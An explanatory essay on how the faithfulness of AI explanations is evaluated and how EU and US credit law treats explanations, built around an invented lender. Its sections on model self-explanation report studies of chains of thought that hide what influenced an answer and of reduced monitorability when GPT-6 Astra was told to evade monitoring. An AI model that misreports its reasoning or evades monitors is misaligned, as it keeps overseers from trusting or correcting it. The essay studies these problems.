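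Comprehensiveness should be high, because the output should depend on what the explanation cites. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because the cited parts should be enough to produce the output by themselves.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A hypothetical borrower, whom the paper uses for another purpose, helps show why. Late payments raise her risk score by 3, and recent credit checks raise it by 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of her credit limit raise it by 4, but only when they occur together. Her total is 9.5.

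| Reason cited | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 9.5 − 6.5 = 3 | 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 |
| Heavy use of credit | 9.5 − 5.5 = 4 | 9.5 − 0 = 9.5 |

Heavy use of credit is the better explanation by the first measure, but late payments are better by the second. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that such tests assume each input contributes independently, but two of her inputs don't.

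The two measures test different claims, and neither is wrong. "Because of your late payments" may mean that the score depended on the late payments, or that they would have raised it on their own. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a tester has to decide which meaning applies, and that this depends on what people will use the explanation for. A borrower who wants to lower her score needs to know what it depends on, so comprehensiveness is the better measure for her.

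A third measure, *infidelity*, checks the size of the effects that an explanation predicts:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

If our lender writes that each thousand of debt lowers the score by two points, the refused applicant can predict that cutting her debt from 15 thousand to 10 thousand will raise her score by 10. That prediction is correct, so the squared error is 0. If the lender had written one point instead of two, she would predict a rise of 5, and the squared error would be 25.

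Some bad explanations still do well on these tests. "Your debt is too low" cites the right input but gets the direction wrong. Neither comprehensiveness nor sufficiency can detect this error, because both depend only on which inputs an explanation cites. An explanation that cites every input gets a good sufficiency score of 0, although it selects nothing. Removing parts of an input can also produce something unlike the model's training data, such as a sentence with half its words missing. The output may then change because of the damage, regardless of which words were removed.

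Researchers in mechanistic interpretability make similar changes to a network's internal parts. This test presupposes that an explanation must describe the mechanism, and even if it must, several different explanations can get perfect scores.

### Asking people to predict

In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a test called *forward simulation*. People see an input and an explanation, but not the model, and try to predict the output. For language models, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a related test of *counterfactual simulatability*, in which people use a model's explanation to predict how the model will behave in other cases.

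The test fits Hempel's view, which tied explanation to prediction, and the view that understanding is an ability. But it has the same weakness as Hempel's model, which counts a falling barometer reading as an explanation of a storm even though the reading only predicts the storm and doesn't cause it.

Suppose three groups of readers each get one of the lender's letters and predict the model's decisions on six other applicants. The first group gets the formula and does the arithmetic correctly. The second reads "You missed a payment" and expects the model to reject everyone who has missed a payment and approve everyone else. The third reads "Your debt is 15, and at 10 you would have been approved" and assumes that 10 is the maximum debt for any applicant.

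| Income | Debt | Missed a payment | Model's result | Formula | Missed payment | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | no | approved | right | right | right |
| 40 | 18 | yes | refused | right | right | right |
| 40 | 20 | yes | refused | right | right | right |
| 60 | 15 | no | approved | right | right | wrong |
| 40 | 15 | no | refused | right | wrong | right |
| 40 | 5 | yes | approved | right | wrong | right |

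If the lender tested only the first four cases, the false letter would get a perfect score and beat the true letter about debt. The last two cases reverse the order. One combines the refused applicant's own figures with a clean payment record, and the other combines a typical applicant's figures with a missed payment. The lender therefore has to include cases like these, because a random sample of its files might contain hardly any.

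The experimenter also needs a group that gets no explanation, since some people will guess correctly from the input alone. And the explanation must not reveal the answer. "His debt is too high for us to lend to him" lets anyone predict a refusal, whether or not debt affected the decision.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, recommends combining prediction tasks with interviews. An interviewer who asked the second group how they had made their predictions would learn that they were looking at payment records.

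### Better decisions and satisfied users

One can also measure whether people and a program make better decisions together when the program explains itself. Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate this joint performance as well as the program and its users separately. The test fits theories that judge an explanation by its use. In Harding and colleagues' theory, for example, an explanation is good to the extent that it raises the listener's expected reward.

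Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that would pass this test with explanations that are false by design. The system answers questions about a text and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Suppose the system gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A user who always accepts its answers also gets 80 right. A user who accepts an answer when the highlighting looks sensible, and reverses it otherwise, gets all 100 right, even though the highlighted words played no part in producing the system's answers.

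No real system would be so convenient, because it would have to detect its own errors. But if its explanations tend to look better when it is right, they will help users to some extent. Such a system may be well worth having, and someone who cares only about decisions has no reason to object to it. But the highlighted words would not help an engineer repair it.

The simplest test is to ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation. This presupposes a descriptive theory, on which a good explanation is one that people accept. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes another common way to measure plausibility, by comparing an explanation with one that a person wrote for the same case. The paper argues that researchers shouldn't treat a single human answer as the standard, because ambiguous questions can have several valid explanations. Both methods can favour a false explanation.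 Users in an earlier experiment were satisfied with explanations that carried no useful information, and if clerks often blame missed payments, a letter that does the same will closely match a human explanation even when it is false.

Here are illustrative scores for the lender's three letters. The predictions come from the invented cases above. The other figures are guesses, since nobody has tested these letters on people.

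| Letter | Faithfulness (0–10) | Correct predictions (out of 6) | Likely appeal (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula and threshold | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| "You missed a payment" | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| "Your debt is 15, and at 10 you would have been approved" | 7 | 5 | 7 |

The letter about debt contains nothing false, but it loses points for faithfulness because it leaves out income. The lender shouldn't add each letter's scores together, because a pleasant style could then offset a false cause.

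Real models can also do well on one measure and badly on another. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments with training methods meant to stop models from relying on shortcuts, irrelevant features that happen to accompany the right answer. One method could make the models perform better when the shortcut stopped working, yet lower the measured fidelity of their explanations. Two others improved plausibility more consistently than fidelity. So a researcher can't infer that explanations are faithful just because they look right or because the model has become more reliable.

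### When a model explains itself

A language model can write an account of its own reasoning, either before its answer (a *chain of thought*) or afterwards, when asked. These accounts are currently the hardest case for all the tests. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many explanations, so their accounts tend to sound like something a person would say. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites several studies that found them highly plausible. The tests of faithfulness are less settled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes these tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

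Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested *reasoning models*, which developers train to solve problems by writing a long chain of thought first. The test had four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice exam question.
2. It answers the question again with a cue added, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D".
3. The researchers keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the one in the cue.
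4. A second language model judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges the cue's influence.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged the professor's influence in 59 percent of these cases, compared with 7 percent for a non-reasoning model built on the same base. The rates depended heavily on the cue. When a black square marked the correct answers to some easy example questions and then one option in the real question, R1 acknowledged following the square in 25 percent of cases. When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", hardly any model ever acknowledged it.

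This is an interventionist test because the researchers change the input and check whether the model's explanation includes what made the difference. A model could pass by citing the professor every time, even when the professor had no effect. Chua and Evans therefore also used a score that penalizes such false attributions, and the reasoning models still did better. A few of the answer changes may have been unrelated to the cue, since models change 1 to 5 percent of their answers for no obvious reason.

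In a further experiment, Chua and Evans used another language model, GPT-4o, to grade answers that acknowledged the cue and answers that hid it. GPT-4o gave higher grades to the answers that hid it, so a rough test of quality ranked the answers in the opposite order to a test of faithfulness. If developers use similar graders in training, they reward models for leaving out what influenced them. Chua and Evans suggest this as one reason why non-reasoning models did so badly, but they did not have access to the graders that developers actually use.

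*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tests for unfaithful reasoning without adding any cue. It uses 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite correct answers, such as whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both, with explanations that sound reasonable only when read separately. The first explanation was that the river is in the northern hemisphere and the salt flat isn't, and the second was that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other.

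Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of reversed questions as unfaithful if a model answered one much less accurately than the other and its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no. The rate was 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. They acknowledge that rewording a question might make a model recall different facts, which would produce the same pattern without any made-up reasons. Consistent answers don't prove that the reasoning is faithful either.

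R1 therefore appears unfaithful 41 percent of the time in one study and less than half a percent of the time in the other. These figures are compatible because Chua and Evans counted only answers that a cue had already changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including many that gave the model no reason to invent anything. A faithfulness rate means little unless the reader knows how it was measured. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

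Another test, used in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), is to cut off a model's chain of thought after each sentence and ask for its answer immediately. If the answer stays the same from the second sentence onwards, the remaining sentences probably did nothing to produce it. They may still correctly describe why the model gave that answer, just as a person can decide first and explain truthfully afterwards. If the answer changes, the text affected it, but not necessarily through the reasons it gives.

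### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced parts of the computation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare them with the model's own account. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes how the model adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates roughly how large the sum is, while another works out the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead describes the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1.

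The school method is a good explanation of why 95 is the right answer, but a false account of how the model reached it. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing the calculations.

Most tests would miss this. Users would find the account convincing, and it would help them predict the model's answers, because the school method gives the same result as the model whenever the model is right. Nor would it harm decisions that users make together with the model. If the two methods go wrong in different ways, the model's errors might eventually reveal the difference, but otherwise one has to examine the model's internal workings.

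In another case, the researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number. It sometimes claimed to have calculated the answer, but they found no trace of a calculation. A lender could not inspect a model this way for every loan it refuses, because the method is still slow and incomplete. Anthropic said that it captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that understanding the result took a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words.

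### Reading a model's reasoning in 2026

Developers also read chains of thought to catch models misbehaving. This requires *monitorability*, meaning that a reader can detect what matters from what the model writes. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, because a model's account can appear faithful yet omit key factors.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in its safety documentation a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" (quoted by Gizmodo). OpenAI said its findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. The tests therefore mainly show what the model can do when told to, not how often its ordinary reasoning misleads a reader. OpenAI also said Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety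 restrictions. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder". According to the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found monitoring weaker again in some tests of a later version.

Inc. Russia describes a study in which OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. They also traced the decline to the models' design, training methods and efforts to save computing power, so it may not be an inevitable result of greater ability. A smaller model that writes out its reasoning at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. The researchers warn that a model's ability to control what it writes doesn't prove an intention to deceive.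 They recommend checking the model's actions, results and internal processes as well as its text.

### First the cause, then the words

A fluent account may not reliably report what caused the output, so a designer can first establish what produced it, then select from the findings and phrase them for the listener. Zhong (2026) proposes a general plan of this kind in *GFGE*. The system collects evidence about its data, model and output, and records where each finding came from and what it assumes. It then builds an account to suit the recipient's question, and anyone can trace each statement back to the evidence. The proposal is conceptual, and Zhong acknowledges that following it doesn't guarantee that an explanation will be faithful or understood.

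*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) divides the work in a similar way in medicine. An attribution method scores the contributions to a prediction, and a language model turns the scores into prose. To evaluate the prose, the researchers split it into single claims, following a fact-checking technique for long texts that verifies each claim against a source. If the source is the list of scores, this check will catch any claim the language model invented, but not mistakes in the scores themselves, which need a separate test.

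Selection can mislead even when the first stage makes no mistakes. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to give a refused borrower. The method starts from an approved borrower's profile and switches the factors one at a time to the refused borrower's values. It does this in every possible order and averages the effect of each switch. For the borrower with a risk score of 9.5, the short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4, but only when both are present. Whichever is switched second gets the whole 4, and each is second in half of the orders, so each averages 2. Late payments get 3 and credit checks get 2.5.

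A letter with room for two reasons will therefore cite the late payments and the credit checks. Both are true causes, but correcting her use of credit alone would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either of them. If the lender's figure for her use of credit is wrong, the letter gives her no reason to check it.

The lender could instead rank each factor by what would happen if it alone were set to a typical value. That works for her but fails when either of two problems is enough for a refusal, as with the applicant who has an income of 20 and a debt of 15. Correcting only one of them would not overturn the refusal, so a lender that cites only causes that would overturn it on their own will find nothing to cite. It has to test combinations as well as single causes.

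The choice of comparison can also change the selected reason. Compared with someone who earns 40 and owes 10, our first applicant loses 10 points, all because of her debt. Compared with someone who earns 50 and owes 15, she also loses 10 points, but all because of her income. Both of these people only just get approved. Shanklin and colleagues recommend a comparison close to the approval threshold, which makes sense for someone who wants to know where she fell short. But a lender that can choose any such person for the comparison can choose which reason to give. Averaging over everyone who just passed would give the lender less freedom to do this.

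Whichever reason the lender picks, it should still ask readers of the finished letter whether the neighbour who earns 60 would get the loan. If they wrongly predict a refusal, the lender can add to the letter that a higher income would also have helped, and ask again.

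## Which standard do laws and official guidance apply?

The law in both the European Union and the United States gives applicants some right to reasons when a lender refuses them. The legal texts contain both kinds of standard, though they don't mention theories of explanation. Some of their wording concerns what the lender's software did, and some concerns what the applicant can understand. The lender in our example is invented, so no court has ruled on its three replies, and any verdict on them is an inference from the legal texts.

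### A right to "meaningful information"

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and expected consequences. Article 12 requires the organisation to answer in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language".

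The right covers decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Lenders often buy credit scores from another company, and the scoring company could then argue that it had made no decision. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely closed that gap in a case about the German company SCHUFA. It held that automated credit scoring can itself count as an automated decision, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes.

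It was less clear whether any of this amounted to a right to an explanation. The GDPR's preamble mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but the preamble only guides interpretation. The binding safeguards listed in Article 22 include human intervention and the chance to contest the decision, but not an explanation.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with this question. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, although, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. A second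 court then had to work out what the company should send her, and appointed an expert, who asked for:

- the personal data that went into each factor;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the rest. The first three items would give her the kind of derivation that Hempel wanted. The list of scores would also help her find out whether the company had used that rule. If our lender had to send the applicant such a list with everyone's data, the applicant might find someone with her income, her debt and a clean payment record whom the model also refused. She would then know that the letter about the missed payment was false.

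According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal site, the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017.

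The Court derived these requirements mainly from the purpose of the right. According to datenrecht.ch, it held that in this context the right exists chiefly so that people can state their view and contest the decision. Woodward also defends his norms by appealing to a purpose.

### What gives way

An explanation must faithfully describe the procedure "actually applied" and be "intelligible" to its audience. These requirements can conflict, because the more fully a letter describes a complicated model, the fewer people can follow it. The Court accepted less complete explanations in that case, so it may be enough to show how a few well-chosen changes to the data would have changed the result, even though this leaves out most of the model. But nothing in the judgment allows a lender to describe a simpler procedure instead of the one it applied.

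The Court also did not ask whether the recipient finds the explanation satisfying. Someone can understand why a lender refused her and still think the reason is a bad one. "Intelligible" is therefore a weaker requirement than "plausible" as researchers on explainable AI use the word, and it does not excuse a lender for giving a convincing but false explanation.

The judgment is harder to satisfy for the lender whose model has a billion adjustable numbers. A complete record of the computation, even an accurate one, would not satisfy Article 15, and the Court held that complexity does not release an organisation from its duty to explain. A lender that can't produce a description both true and intelligible may therefore have to use a simpler model. The Court did not require this, but it is hard to see what else such a lender could do.

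The missed-payment explanation would fail under Article 15 because it is false. The formula is a closer case. According to datenrecht.ch, the Court rejected the mere transmission of a *complex* formula, and ours has only one multiplication and one subtraction. The press release, which isn't binding, rejects the mere communication of "an algorithm", without the word "complex". A letter that set out the sum with the applicant's own figures (40 − 2 × 15 = 10, when she needed 20) would have a good chance of meeting the standard. Sending only the formula would be riskier.

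The reply about debt looks most like what the Court suggested, but it never mentions the applicant's income, and she must be able to understand which of her data the lender used. A safer reply would be "On your income of 40, a debt of 10 would have been enough."

### The AI Act and its postponed rules

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. Its text, in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a "high-risk" AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, except the systems under point 2. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

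This right covers some decisions that Article 15(1)(h) may not, because it doesn't require the software to have decided alone. A clerk who reads the score and signs the refusal has still acted on the system's output. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) notes that credit scoring is on the Annex III list. Our lender might still be exempt, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The lender's formula is probably not an AI system in the legal sense if someone there chose to count debt double, but it probably is if the software learned the same formula from past loans.

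The false letter should fail under Article 86 too, because a missed payment that played no part in the decision can't be one of its main elements, even though the article doesn't contain the words "accurate" or "actually applied". The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively, which would bring the article close to the CJEU's reading of the GDPR. The reply about debt gives a main element but doesn't describe the system's role, so the lender would have to add something like "Our software calculated your score, and nobody reviewed the result."

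It has become hard to say when the right begins to apply. The AI Omnibus, adopted in July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amends the AI Act and postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which the European Commission's *Article 86* page places in Chapter IX, under "Remedies". The general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands, so on a literal reading Article 86 already applies.

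But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. One could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 cannot yet apply to any credit decision. Against this, one could argue that the list in Annex III identifies the systems well enough without the classification rule. The second reading protects applicants better, while the first fits the aim of giving companies more time. Until a court or regulator decides, a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

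Under another amendment, which could matter for longer, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers the "operators" of such systems, a term that includes the organisations using them. A private lender that keeps an old scoring model unchanged might therefore not have to give an explanation under Article 86 even in 2028, but it would still have to give one under the GDPR, whose rights the AI Act leaves in place.

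### Two principles kept apart

American guidance separates the two standards more clearly. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, propose that an explainable system should meet these principles:

1. **Explanation:** it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
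2. **Meaningful:** its intended audience can understand the explanations.
3. **Explanation accuracy:** the explanations correctly reflect why it produced the output, or how it works.
4. **Knowledge limits:** it operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so even the letter about the missed payment might meet it. The letter would probably meet the second principle too, but it would fail the third. The formula would meet the third but fail the second for many applicants. The second principle depends on the audience, so a bank's own engineers might find the formula meaningful.

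NIST also distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, so a letter can accurately explain a refusal that rests on a clerk's typing error. It recognises that a detailed explanation may be accurate but hard for some people to understand, and it doesn't specify whether accuracy or ease of understanding should generally take priority. NIST can leave this open because its principles are voluntary, but a court deciding whether a letter was lawful would have to choose.

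### Specific reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Lenders must provide a statement of reasons either automatically or at the applicant's request. The statement must be specific and include the principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or refer to its internal standards.

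The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Citing the missed payment would not meet this requirement. The regulation's sample form lists possible reasons, including "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income". If a clerk ticked the first when the second was true, the letter would still look normal.

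The commentary requires less detail. It says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that a lender need not tell her how or why a factor counted against her. The lender can cite "length of residence" without saying whether she had lived there for too short a time. By Woodward's standard this is a poor explanation, because it doesn't show her what would have changed the result. The reply about debt gives her more than Regulation B requires and would almost certainly comply. The formula might not, because it lists everything that affects the score without identifying a principal reason.

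A lender also has some freedom in choosing that reason. The commentary lets it compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. This choice can determine whether the letter cites her debt or her income.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for Regulation B, issued a circular about lenders that use complex algorithms. It said that a lender isn't excused from the duty because it doesn't understand its own model. It also warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that a lender has to be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. In effect, the CFPB asks lenders for tests of faithfulness that researchers still disagree about.

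Agencies can easily withdraw such guidance, as the CFPB did with 67 documents at once in May 2025. Whatever the current standing of the 2022 circular, the Act and Regulation B still require a lender that uses an algorithm to give specific and accurate reasons.

### The three replies compared

These are the likely results if the lender sent each reply exactly as it stands:

| Reply | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | NIST's principles | US Regulation B |
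|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula and threshold | Doubtful: may not be intelligible | Doubtful: may not be clear | Accurate, but perhaps not meaningful to her | Doubtful: picks out no principal reason |
| "You missed a payment" | Fails: false | Fails: false | Meaningful but not accurate | Fails: false |
| "Your debt is 15, and at 10 you would have been approved" | Probably passes, more safely if it mentions income | Incomplete: omits the system's role | Probably meaningful and accurate | Passes |

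The false letter does worst under all three laws, although it might please the applicant most. The lender could fix the formula's defects by adding a sentence or two, but no added sentence would make the missed payment an acceptable explanation.

### Who can check the letter?

The applicant is often the last to discover that a letter is false. She can judge whether she understands it, but to find out whether it is true she would need access to the model or to other people's results, which companies describe as trade secrets or as other people's personal data.

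In the Austrian case, the CJEU held that a company that considers such information protected must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule generally denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The authority might then receive the formula and the list of scores, while the applicant receives two sentences about her debt and income. This division would make sense if someone at the authority reran the model with a clean payment record and compared the result with the letter. Under the judgment, the authority gets the information it needs for this check only when there is a dispute about what the company must disclose. An applicant who finds the story about the missed payment convincing has no reason to start such a dispute.
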